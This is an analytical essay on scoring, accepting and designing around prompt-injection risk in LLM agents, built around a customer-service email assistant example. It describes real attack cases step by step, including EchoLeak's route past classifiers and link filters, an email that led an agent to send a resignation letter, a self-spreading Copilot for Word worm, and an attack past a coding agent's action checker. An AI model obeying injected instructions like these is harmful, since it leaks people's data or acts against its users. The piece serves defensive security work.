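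In two studies of an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors, Nagaraja and Bahsi tried to rate whole attacks instead of single flaws. Both studies use attack trees, which have the attacker's goal at the top and the steps toward it branching out below. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps the attacker must complete together.

The first study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, works through one goal, interfering with medical procedures. The researchers rated likelihood from 1 to 5 by how much medical and technical knowledge an attack needs, using the most plausible path to each risk. Prompt injection got a 4 because an attacker needs only ordinary access and no medical knowledge. Multiplying likelihood by impact gave misdiagnosis of a critical illness the highest score, 4 × 5 = 20, followed by corrupted medication advice at 16, unauthorized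 procedures at 12 and mixing up patients' information at 9.

That order is plausible, but the researchers chose the likelihoods by their own judgment and left checking them with medical and security experts for later work. The scale defines 4 as an attack with known techniques and moderate defenses. That would describe prompt injection against almost any assistant, whether its measured success rate was 1 or 50 percent.

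The second study replaces these judgments with CVSS exploitability values taken from known vulnerabilities that resemble each step. For prompt injection, the researchers used two entries in the CVE list, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. One concerns an email-writing service called EmailGPT, and the other a tool that connects agents to Gmail. The tree uses the exploitability value of the easiest step where the attacker has alternatives, and of the hardest where several steps are necessary. The researchers add impact once, at the goal.

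Prompt injection scored 7.5, the same score calculated for the email assistant. But 13 of the 15 attack branches in the study also scored 7.5, including attacks as different as tampering with the model and taking over a user's session. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to modeling mainly attacks that anyone on the network could easily attempt and giving each goal exactly one severe kind of impact. They argue that the attack trees are still useful because they show where along an attack path a defense would help.

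The numbers start to differ once defenses are in place. Marking off untrusted input and cleaning it up changes attack complexity from low to high, which lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.9. But the study assumes this improvement too, without measuring it, and adaptive attackers have already beaten a defense that relies on markers.

Another rule understates severity, although the study calls it conservative. If half the routes to the model are easy and half are difficult, the study treats the next step as difficult, which lowers the score. A team that secures one of two easy routes would therefore get a better rating, even though the attacker can still use the other.

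Moia and colleagues show how much the setting matters, too. They scored an attack that makes a model run the attacker's code at 8.3 in general, but at 7.1 when it reaches an agent through a malicious email. Impersonating a user scored 6.4 when the model ran in the cloud and 5.0 when it ran on the user's device, where an attacker would need physical access. Scores should change this way because the same flaw does different damage in different systems. But rescoring is easy to get wrong. They write that wasting a user's paid tokens scored higher in one setting because the attacker needed fewer privileges, but in their tables the score falls from 6.9 to 4.8.

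### Ranking by impact first

Microsoft objects to multiplying impact by likelihood. A behavior that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide, so a score lowered by a tiny likelihood encourages teams to dismiss a severe problem. The company recommends that teams set priority by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response. Rare but severe failures may go to people for escalation and review, while frequent ones need automated controls.

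The arithmetic is right, but it shows a problem with measuring failures per interaction more than with multiplying. At five billion interactions a day, one failure in a million is 5,000 failures a day. For an email assistant that handles 1,000 emails a day, the same rate is one failure in about three years. A team that multiplied impact by failures per year would see the difference. Microsoft's warning is most useful against scales that rate likelihood from 1 to 5, because a rater would probably give one in a million a 1 in both cases.

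The advice on responses suits accidents better than attacks. An attacker who finds a wording that works can turn a rare failure into a frequent one within an hour. If a person reviews the email assistant's replies only after they are sent, the record has already gone.

Ranking flaws by impact also requires their impacts to differ. If the worst nearly every agent can do is leak confidential data or take a harmful action, nearly every flaw goes to the top of the list. For example, a company might have three agents that could leak customer records, and CVSS might rate the loss of confidentiality as high for all three. The 13 identical scores in the healthcare study show how easily this happens.

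| Agent | Success per attempt | Records per success | Records lost in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Report writer that reads the whole customer database | 0.01% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Search tool for employees | 20% | 1 | 200 |

A rater using a 1 to 5 scale for likelihood might rank the report writer last. Microsoft's rule would rank it first if the team measures impact in records rather than just calling it "high". This is the strongest case for the rule, because a better attacker could raise the report writer's low success rate more easily than any other figure.

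The other two agents each lose one record per successful attack, so they tie on impact. The team could compare their success rates, which favors fixing the search tool first, or the number of people who can attack them, which favors the email assistant because it accepts email from anyone. It could also consider whether the company would notice an attack and could undo the harm. Likelihood therefore comes back in as a tiebreaker, and when many agents tie, it determines most of the ranking.

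Teams can also reduce the number of ties by changing the system. If the lookup tool returned only the sender's own record, the model would be just as easy to trick, but the worst case would be much milder. Each fix has a cost, so a team may reasonably start with a low-cost one. To help teams compare fixes, Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the cost of each control from 1 to 4, with separating instructions from data at 1 and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions at 4.

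### Whether susceptibility is a vulnerability at all

All of these ratings assume there is a vulnerability to rate. Some vendors would say that a model's tendency to follow injected text isn't one. Every current model has this tendency, nobody can patch it like a coding mistake, and it doesn't violate any specification. If each wording that worked counted as a separate vulnerability, the list would never end.

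OpenAI took roughly this view in 2023 when it opened its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. It excluded model safety problems, which it said were not discrete bugs that someone can directly fix, unless they also had a verifiable effect on security. Google's October 2025 bounty for AI products likewise excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what a model says, but it pays for attacks that make a product act against the victim's interests or leak the victim's data. Under such rules, a prompt that tricks the email assistant into writing an insulting poem earns nothing, but the same prompt could earn a reward if it also obtained another customer's record.

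The best-known contrasting case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents, and published it in June 2025. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions, which the employee doesn't need to open. When the employee later asks Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material and puts some of that material into the web address of an image. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

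Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, which CVSS 3.1 allows only when attack complexity is low, and fixed it on its own servers. The attack relied on gaps in three defenses as well as on the model's susceptibility to injected instructions. The email was worded as if it were meant for a person, which got it past a classifier that looks for such instructions. An unusual link format got past a filter that removes outside links, and a Microsoft Teams address got past the browser's restrictions on where images may come from. Developers can close the last two gaps and test that they are closed. A reviewer can therefore treat EchoLeak as a vulnerability in Copilot without deciding whether the model's susceptibility is one.

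By contrast, when a security engineer reported several problems in Copilot, including one that revealed its system prompt, Microsoft declined in early 2026 to treat them as vulnerabilities. This is consistent with its treatment of EchoLeak if the test is whether the attacker gained access to somebody else's data. It also means that system prompt leakage, which is on OWASP's Top 10, may not count as a vulnerability to the vendor.

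The test works less well when one company makes the tool and another builds the agent. The second healthcare study scored prompt injection using the CVE entry for LangChain's Gmail tool. According to the entry, a malicious email could lead to the attacker's code running. LangChain disputes the entry because the code-execution problem came from code that users had written against its security advice. Both sides could be right about the facts and still disagree about who is responsible for the flaw.

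The attack on the email assistant would meet the test of reaching somebody else's data, but it would probably never get a CVE number, because the CVE list covers products that many organizations use and the company built this assistant for itself. The model's developer could also reasonably say that the company chose to let the lookup tool return any customer's record. So no vendor will issue a score or a patch, and the company has to rate the flaw and decide what to do about it.

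## Accepting the risk that remains

If the company keeps the email assistant running, there is some chance that it will send a customer's record to a stranger, whether or not anyone there has decided to accept that risk. Something similar seems to have happened at Cline, which makes a coding agent and used a second agent to sort problem reports from the public. A researcher, Adnan Khan, told Cline that an instruction in the title of a report could lead, after several steps, to the theft of the credentials it used to publish its software. The software developer Simon Willison, who has collected cases of prompt injection for years, writes that Cline did not act promptly on Khan's warning and that an anonymous attacker then published a tampered release. The release only installed another program, so the damage was small.

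### What counts as accepting a risk

Security standards define accepting a risk as a deliberate decision. ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management, defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". SNIA's *risk acceptance*, a dictionary entry from a data-storage trade association, repeats this definition and adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), usually cited as ISO/IEC 27005, has clauses on acceptance criteria, risk owners, documentation and review. According to PECB, a certification company, this edition no longer has a separate acceptance stage, and the decision to accept a risk is now part of choosing safeguards.

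The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the owner an authorizing official, which its glossary entry *authorizing official* defines as someone with the authority to take formal responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. NIST's *Acceptable Risk* defines that level as residual risk within the organization's appetite and tolerance. A tolerance can also limit how uncertain an estimate may be, according to NIST definitions collected by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. That limit matters for a language model, where the uncertainty may worry an owner more than the estimate does. The owner must also give a reason, because an organization may accept a risk only "with appropriate justification or rationale", according to the NIST control reprinted in Open Security Architecture's *RA-07 Risk Response*.

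NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* lets the people who run a system attach a rebuttal to the assessors' findings, but doesn't let them change the findings. The authorizing official reads both before accepting the risk. For the email assistant, the developers could argue that the testers' 1 percent figure is too high, but they couldn't edit it.

Accepting a risk in this sense depends on an estimate that stays roughly true until the next review. It is also much easier to justify when the organization accepting the risk would bear the loss. The standards don't require this, and NIST's framework has the official also consider risks to individuals and other organizations. But a company arguably needs permission to risk its customers' privacy, whereas it needs none to risk its own money.

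### Why some risk is normal

Microsoft writes that residual risk in an AI system is not a failure of engineering. David C tells security teams and risk owners that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can fully mitigate, and advises them to beware of any product that claims to stop it.

OpenAI says much the same about its own browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on things for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack this agent. The attacking model could try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning about it, and revise the injection before committing to it. One attack it found was an email that told the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief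 executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, but says prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Microsoft and OpenAI sell agents, so they have a commercial reason to present the remaining risk as a normal part of the technology. The NCSC has no such reason, and neither vendor treats the risk as a blanket excuse. Microsoft advises teams to decide early what a system should never do, and to rethink any feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm rather than accept the risk by default. Similarly, David C says that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

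Blankson (2025), writing for the security association ISC2, reads NIST's guidance as allowing a risk to be accepted when mitigation would cost more, or be more complex, than the risk's likelihood or impact warrants. Because nobody can solve prompt injection, it is reasonable to accept that the email assistant's model can be tricked. But limiting the lookup tool to the sender's own record is ordinary programming work, so the same reasoning doesn't justify letting a tricked model read every customer's record.

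### When the model or the attackers change

One objection is that the estimate can become outdated without warning. OpenAI gave its newly trained agent to all Atlas users at once. The update was meant to make them safer and may well have done so. But anyone who had measured how often attacks succeeded against the old agent now had a figure for a model they no longer used. They couldn't get a new figure from OpenAI either. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

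In FedRAMP, the program through which US agencies approve cloud services, providers describe the types of change that would affect the risk, and officials have to approve them, according to guidance on the site ATO Pathways. Officials also renew each authorization at a set frequency. A company could do the same with a language model and repeat its attack tests whenever the version changes. If it rents the model, it could ask the vendor for a fixed version and for notice before that version is withdrawn.

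The procedure works only for changes the company hears about, and an estimate can become outdated even if the system hasn't changed. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode where a second model checks each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic commissioned the test. None of the 720 attack attempts succeeded, which would put the success rate below about 0.4 percent if the attempts were independent. In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on the same mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. It tricked the agent into running code hidden in a file it had downloaded.

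Willison, who reports both results, accepted a reader's correction that this was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. So the July test may have been right about the attacks it covered, but an owner who took its result as the chance of any hijacking of the agent would have been badly wrong within weeks. The practical answer is to set short review periods and to review early after news of a successful attack on the same product.

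### When many companies share one model

Suppose 1,000 companies each accept a 1 percent yearly chance of a serious leak. If the leaks have separate causes, about ten companies have one in a typical year. If they all depend on one weakness in one model, nothing may happen for decades, and then all 1,000 have a leak in the same month. Each company's risk is 1 percent a year either way, so the difference doesn't appear in any single acceptance record.

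A worm could produce that second pattern. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Instructions hidden in a document can make Copilot alter the text it is drafting and copy the instructions into the new document, so they spread to whoever uses it next. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare before Måløy published, and Willison writes that no mitigation yet covers the whole class of attack.

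Someone defending acceptance could answer that ordinary software has always been like this, since thousands of companies run the same login server. A shared service also spreads repairs quickly. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and OpenAI could retrain the agent that all Atlas users share. But each such repair also suddenly changes the system for every user, which invalidates the estimates. Quick repairs also help less when, as with the Word attack, the vendor can close one route but not the whole class of attacks.

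A company can address only the part of this objection that concerns its own systems. Its email assistant, report writer and employee search tool may all use the same model, with a different manager accepting the risk of each. NIST warns that a risk accepted for one business function can affect the risk to others. One person should therefore keep a list of every risk acceptance that depends on a given model, and reopen all of them when a new attack on that model appears.

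### When customers bear the loss

The customer whose record goes to a stranger never agreed to the risk and may not know the assistant exists. The same was true in an attack on Superhuman, an email program. According to Willison, an injected email made its assistant send the attacker the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. The user had chosen to use Superhuman, but the people who wrote those messages had not. Hackers also took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to link each account to a new email address. This hardly counts as prompt injection, but it harmed account owners who had taken no part in the conversation.

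Vendors give users some choice about how much risk to accept. OpenAI recommends its Lockdown Mode, which limits the ways its assistant can send data out, for people at higher risk. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible. A stranger who writes to one of these users can't make these choices.

The best defense of accepting a risk that falls on customers is that companies have always taken risks with other people's data, and that a human clerk also sometimes sends a letter to the wrong address. Refusing every risk to third parties would rule out most services that keep records. That is fair, but it only justifies decisions that take customers into account, and the company can set its own risk tolerance without doing so. NIST's framework offers one way to correct for this by making a senior privacy official in US agencies accountable for assessing the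 privacy controls, whoever carries out the assessment. The company could likewise have its privacy officer comment on the decision. It could also promise to compensate affected customers and let any customer keep their record out of the assistant's reach.

European law goes further for some systems. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. They have to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those they can't eliminate, and give information to the organizations that use the system. They must then judge the remaining risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They also have to test systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, so the legislators evidently expected some systems to fail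 some of the time. The article doesn't say what level of risk is acceptable, so the provider still makes that judgment, although it has to justify it in terms of the harm to other people.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed providers' high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety rules. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries is probably not high-risk. David C's example of a model that scores CVs for a recruiter would be, because the list includes recruitment. For the email assistant, the EU's data protection law matters more, since it already requires companies to protect the data they hold with security appropriate to the risk to the people it describes.

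### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Rehberger raises a different worry, that accepting a risk gets easier every time nothing happens. He borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance", which describes how organizations grow so used to breaking their own safety rules that they stop noticing. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) had already applied the term to computer security, starting from a Gulfstream jet that crashed on takeoff in 2014 after its pilots had repeatedly ignored checklists and warning signs. Rehberger argues that vendors now let models take consequential actions, find that it usually goes well, and drop human oversight because they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

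At 1,000 emails a day, a year without a known leak puts the email assistant's leak rate on ordinary emails below about 0.001 percent. But it is weak evidence that the assistant can withstand attackers. There may have been none that year, or one may have succeeded without the company knowing, since someone who obtains another customer's record is unlikely to report it.

David C's history of SQL injection suggests that a new kind of attack does little harm in its early years. SQL injection was described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had dealt with the risk. On the other hand, Willison predicted a coding agent security disaster for 2026 and was still waiting for it in August. Warnings that don't come true wear people down, and a manager who has heard this one for years has some reason to discount it.

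A period without incidents is better evidence of security if people were attacking the system during it. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison was surprised and impressed, but he thought the result gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker, and he still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. The company's assistant also has a harder job, because it has to give customer records to the right people, whereas Irarrázaval's could refuse every request for the secret.

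A written acceptance can help against normalization because it states a limit that an outsider can compare with what the company now does. But it can make normalization worse if the owner renews it each year by only changing the date. Blankson warns that acceptance can turn from a conscious choice into a routine shortcut. Renewal should require new evidence, such as a fresh attack test, and a clean incident log shouldn't count.

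### Whether 99 percent is good enough

Willison's objection would rule out accepting many risks from the start. People often tell him that a defense against prompt injection that works 99 percent of the time is still worthwhile, because no security fix is perfect. Willison (2025) replies that parameterized queries do stop SQL injection completely, and that if he applies them incorrectly and someone reports the mistake, he can fix it and be fully protected again. If the defense against SQL injection were only 99 percent effective, he argues, nothing that relies on such databases would be safe.

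The Economist argued the opposite in September 2025. Victorian engineers couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron, so they built bridges stronger than necessary, and the magazine wanted AI engineers to think in terms of tolerances and redundancy too. Willison (2025) mostly agrees with this approach for building software on language models, but not for securing it. In security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker, unlike weak iron, will look for the 1 percent and find it.

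This is convincing when the attacker can keep trying, can reuse whatever works, and gains a lot from one success. That is true of the report writer that reads the whole customer database, and it would be true of an assistant that could transfer money. In such cases the company should change the design, and Willison prefers to remove the agent's means of sending data out.

His argument is weaker in other situations. Many failures are accidents, and nobody searches for the 1 percent of emails in which the assistant confuses two customers with the same name. Some attackers don't search either, because they send one email to each of 10,000 companies and move on. A defense that stops 99 percent of those emails reduces the number of victims from perhaps 10,000 to 100, unless the attackers have already found a wording that beats it on the same model elsewhere. A successful attack may also gain little,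 such as a single record with no payment details.

Relying on human approval may also be worse. Anthropic paid 1,053 developers to work with its coding agent and, once in each session, replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 percent of them refused it. Anthropic says its automatic checks would have blocked 89 percent of these actions. Anthropic was testing its own product, but Willison finds it entirely plausible that people tire of approving requests. He still worries about the 11 percent that the checks would miss. A company that replaces human approval with such checks is probably better protected against accidents, but the comparison is less clear for attacks, because an attacker can study an automatic check and look for a way past it.

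The comparison with SQL injection shows that it is reasonable to want a complete fix, but not that one exists for language models, and Willison doesn't claim that it does. A company therefore has to choose between an imperfect assistant, a redesigned one, and none. The 99 percent figure isn't enough to decide this, because the company also needs to know how many attempts an attacker gets and what each success is worth.

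### A record for the email assistant

*Risk Acceptance in GRC*, a guide from SmartSuite, which sells software for managing risk acceptance records, gives "The business accepts the risk" as an example of a weak record. Its strong example names an owner, a 45-day period, a reason for the delay and the safeguards in the meantime. The record below follows that pattern, with invented figures. It covers the version of the assistant whose lookup tool can return any customer's record, while the developers work on restricting the tool.

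| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone who emails the assistant gets it to send them another customer's name, address and order history. The records hold no payment details. |
| Owner | The director of customer service, who can switch the assistant off and whose budget pays any compensation. The privacy officer has read the test results and added comments. |
| Estimate | 20 successes in 2,000 attack emails on the current model, by testers who could revise their attacks. No wording worked more than 3 times in 50. |
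| Expected loss | About one record in 60 days, if five attackers a year send 100 emails each. The number of attackers is a guess. |
| Worst case | An attacker finds a wording that always works, and gets 20 records a day for each address they send from until the daily check catches it. |
| Tolerance | Ten records a year from any one system. The expected loss is within this limit and the worst case is not, so the chief operating officer also signs. |
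| Reason for accepting | The lookup tool will return only the sender's own record from December. Many customers write from addresses the company doesn't have on file, and staff need another way to identify them first. |
| Safeguards until then | At most 20 emails a day from one sender. A program checks each day's replies for records sent to the wrong person. Repeated failed lookups raise an alert, because they may come from an attacker refining an email. |
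| Affected customers | The company tells them within three days and compensates them. Any customer can have their record removed from the assistant's reach. |
| Period | October 12 to December 11, 2026. If nobody makes a new decision by then, the assistant loses access to customer records. |
| Reopened early if | The vendor changes the model or its safeguards; the company changes the assistant's instructions, tools or data; someone publishes an attack that works on the same model; testers find a wording that works more than half the time; or the daily check finds one leaked record. |

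The number of attackers is the entry most likely to be wrong. If fifty people attacked the assistant in a year instead of five, the expected loss would be about eight records in 60 days, close to the limit for the whole year. One confirmed leak reopens the decision, so the company would probably find out before losing all eight, as long as the daily check works.

Because access ends on December 11, the company has a reason not to delay. Without that entry, a busy director could leave the assistant running and the risk would stay accepted by default, which is roughly what Microsoft warns against.

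If the developers finish in time, the company will need a new record of the risk it accepts, because the model will still follow some injected instructions. A customer could, for example, learn the €200 settlement limit and claim €199. But the owner could reasonably accept that risk for much longer, since even an injected instruction that worked every time would no longer reach another customer's record.

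## Treating the model as an untrusted component

Once the lookup tool returns only the sender's own record, the company hardly needs to know how often its model follows injected instructions. Several security organizations generalize this approach, advising teams to design everything that surrounds a model as if an attacker might have chosen its output, even if attacks almost never work in tests. The parts left to analyze are then ordinary software, so analysts using component-based threat modeling may again have definite questions to answer. People usually shorten this advice to "treat the model as untrusted", but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

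### What "untrusted" means

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) sorts the components of a system into three classes. A trusted component enforces the security policy on other components and must work flawlessly for the system to be secure. A benign component does not enforce the policy but has sensitive permissions, so designers have to assume that it would break the policy only by accident. An untrusted component has an unknown or suspicious origin, and designers must treat it as deliberately malicious.

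In this vocabulary, a component is "trusted" if a lot depends on it, whether or not it deserves that. Shirey calls a system trustworthy only if someone can validate its behavior convincingly, for example by formal analysis or code review. In the original email assistant, the company instructed the model to discuss only the customer's own account, but no code enforced that rule. The model was therefore trusted by default, although nobody had validated it. A practitioner who drew it inside the company's boundary probably thought of it as benign.

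The untrusted class doesn't fit the model exactly either, because the company knows where the model came from. The email has the suspicious origin, and it can influence anything the model outputs. For a language model, the useful part of the definition is therefore what it tells designers to do. A component is untrusted if the rest of the system handles its output as if an attacker might have chosen it, and a team can treat a model this way even if it has never misbehaved.

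Calling a model "untrusted" only commits the rest of the system to a way of handling it. People often say "unreliable", "compromised" or "malicious" instead, but these words make claims about the model that could be wrong. An unreliable model makes mistakes, such as confusing two customers with the same name. A compromised model is under somebody else's control, either permanently, because of tampered training data, or only while it processes an attacker's email. A malicious model works toward something harmful without anyone steering it.

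Two designs for agents that write and run code both treat the model as untrusted, though they guard against different behavior. *LACUNA* (2026) mainly addresses unreliability, since even an honest model may write code that reaches a resource it shouldn't. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also covers a model that cooperates fully with an attacker. Both call the model "potentially byzantine", meaning that it might do anything, and both rely on a compiler to reject unsafe code before it runs. The second design also includes an optional language model that it does trust, which runs locally and processes classified data. A single design can therefore treat one language model as trusted and another as untrusted, depending on the job each one does.

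### Attacker, deputy or employee

The phrase "models as threat actors" goes back to *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security consultancy NCC Group. A threat actor is anyone who might attack a system. nccdavid counts language models as threat actors in every architecture, and concludes that designers should deny a model any asset they would deny an attacker. Ordinary access controls should protect user records and place the same limits on the model as on the user it serves. nccdavid thinks none of this necessarily requires new security practices.

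David Brauchler of NCC Group turned this into a test in his 2025 conference talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*. The team imagines that a threat actor has replaced every model in the system and works out how the threat model changes. A more precise version replaces only the models that receive untrusted data, which fits his principle that a model should be trusted exactly as much as its least trusted input. A model that reads only the company's own price list would fail the first version and pass the second. Such models are probably rare, because company data contains a lot of text that outsiders wrote. For example, the report writer reads the customer database, where customers typed their own names and complaints.

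David C, writing for the NCSC, describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The idea of a confused deputy comes from an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. As Hardy tells it in *The Confused Deputy*, a compiler there had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

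In Hardy's account, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own license, and no way to specify which one to use. He doesn't blame the code that wrote the debugging output. His solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have pointed the compiler at it.

Programmers can fix a deputy like that one, but David C argues that they can't fix a language model, because it has no firm line between instructions and data. They should instead reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. Hardy's solution still works outside the model, though. If the controlling program gives the lookup tool a reference to the sender's own record, the model doesn't choose the customer, and nothing an attacker writes can change which record the tool returns.

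Quarkslab, a security company, demonstrates a similar point with a medical assistant. The assistant has a tool that returns the history of whichever patient the model names, and an attacker uses it to get another patient's history. The same attack fails after a line is added to the standing instructions limiting the assistant to the logged-in patient. Quarkslab doesn't consider this a fix, because the tool can still return any patient's history.

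David C takes a design rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The company wouldn't let a stranger use its lookup tool, so it shouldn't give the tool to a model that is reading a stranger's email. To apply the rule, the company has to know who wrote the text, but anyone can type a false sender address. A text can also have several writers. If two customers write in one email thread, neither is less trusted than the other, so Brauchler's principle doesn't settle what the model may do. It is safest to let the model do only what both customers may do, which means it can look up neither record.

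OpenAI, among others, compares the model to a gullible employee. Its *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes an attack email that security researchers reported in 2025. The email follows up on restructuring materials that the reader supposedly flagged in a meeting, lists a few action items, and mentions in passing that the reader's AI assistant has full authorization to retrieve employee profiles. It worked 50 percent of the time in a test with one user request. OpenAI says filters usually miss such emails because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

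OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support worker who can give refunds. Customers sometimes mislead the worker, so the employer's software caps refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would work under in the agent's place, and applying the same ones to the agent.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects the comparison between prompt injection and scams. It argues that scams exploit inattention and time pressure in people, who can learn, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. The Decoder suspects OpenAI of shifting responsibility onto users. The flaw is technical, but OpenAI's 2026 advice mostly puts the limits in the software around the agent, which is the developer's responsibility. The suspicion is more justified for OpenAI's Safe Url, which sometimes shows users the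 data an agent is about to send to a third party and asks them to confirm. Users often approve such requests without much thought.

A better objection is that the employee comparison permits too much. A human clerk can probably open any customer's record, and the main protection is that the clerk would find it odd to send one customer's address to another. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues that agents in general expose the part of a security model "that was a person". A company that gave the model only the clerk's written controls would let the model's lookup tool open any customer's record.

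| Version | Picture of the model | Privileges while it reads an outsider's email | Privileges while it reads only the company's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| nccdavid | A possible attacker | None that an attacker shouldn't have | None that an attacker shouldn't have |
| Brauchler's refined test | An agent of everyone who wrote its input | Those of the least trusted writer | The company's |
| David C | A deputy that can't keep requests apart | Those of the email's writer | The company's |
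| OpenAI | An employee whom outsiders try to deceive | Those of a human in the same job | Those of a human in the same job |

### Setting the likelihood to one

The argument that this proposal rescues component-based threat modeling is easiest to follow as a formula. The company's expected loss over a year is

attempts × m × c × damage per success

where m is the chance that the model produces the output the attacker wants, and c is the chance that the rest of the system then lets the harm happen. With the original lookup tool, c is 1, because the tool returns whichever record the model requests. Five attackers who send 100 emails each, with m at 1 percent, get 500 × 0.01 × 1 × 1, or five records a year. The company is relying entirely on m, which an adaptive attacker can raise.

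Under the proposal, the team sets m to 1 and works on c. The original tool would then lose 500 records a year. With the restricted tool, c and the expected loss are both 0 for any m, unless the programmers made a mistake.

David C makes the same point in terms of impact, arguing that if a system calls tools based on a model's output, an attacker can use prompt injection to do anything they could do with direct access to those tools. Microsoft recommends controls that assume the model may misunderstand what people intend, and focuses on limiting the "blast radius", or how far the damage from one failure can spread.

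The practitioner can now ask questions that an engineer can answer from the code, such as whether the lookup tool ever returns a record that doesn't belong to the sender, instead of whether the model would follow an instruction in an email, which nobody could say. The answer about the lookup tool also stays true when the vendor retrains the model or someone publishes a new attack on it, which removes two of the reasons for reopening the company's risk acceptance.

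### The email assistant redrawn

The practitioner redraws the email assistant with the model as an external entity, outside the company's trust boundary. The controlling program, the two tools, the customer records and the log stay inside. The combined text now crosses the boundary to reach the model, so the practitioner assumes an attacker can read all of it, including the company's instructions. The model's output crosses back in, and the practitioner assumes an attacker wrote it. nccdavid advises designers to treat any internal interface that a model can reach as open to the public.

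The next step is to list what an attacker would gain by calling each part directly. The table also covers the version of the assistant that can settle complaints and now has a tool that pays customers up to €200.

| Part that receives the model's output | What an attacker could do by calling it | What ordinary code can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool | Read every customer's record, one name at a time | Return only the record that matches the sender's address |
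| Mail-sending tool | Send any text in the company's name to the apparent sender of an email | Refuse emails whose sender the mail server can't verify, and remove links from replies |
| Settlement tool | Collect €200 for any complaint, real or invented | Pay once per order, and only if the order was late |
| Controlling program | Request one lookup after another to run up costs | Stop after a fixed number of requests per email |
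| Log | Fill it with misleading explanations | Record each request as the program received it, separately from the model's account of it |

The mail-sending tool allows an attack that the first analysis missed. An attacker emails the assistant, forging the victim's address as the sender, and gets the model to write a reply that asks for bank details. The controlling program sends the reply to the victim, who receives a genuine email from a company they know. In the first analysis, the practitioner restricted the tool to programs with a credential, but the controlling program has one. The attack becomes obvious when the practitioner imagines an attacker writing the replies.

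A cap on each action may not be enough. If the code checked only the amount of each settlement, a customer who sent the daily maximum of 20 emails could collect €4,000 a day.

This list covers only where the output goes. Brauchler recommends a matrix that also covers where the input comes from, because an attacker needs both a source they can write to and a destination worth reaching. In the email assistant, the other source is the customer record, which may contain a courier's note that enters the model's input whenever the tool returns the record. A dishonest courier could use a note to put a false payment request into the company's next reply to that customer. Restricting the lookup tool doesn't prevent this, because the record does belong to the customer.

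### What the assumption throws away

Setting m to 1 assumes that every attack on the model succeeds, which makes m useless for ranking systems or models. The employee search tool leaked records 20 times as often per attempt as the email assistant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much easier to attack than Opus 4.5, but both differences disappear under this assumption. A company that took it literally would have no reason to pay for the more resistant model.

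David C doesn't take it literally. He still recommends techniques that make injection harder, such as marking outside content, and he advises teams to watch for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. That advice only makes sense if m is well below 1, since there would be no failed calls to notice if every attack worked the first time.

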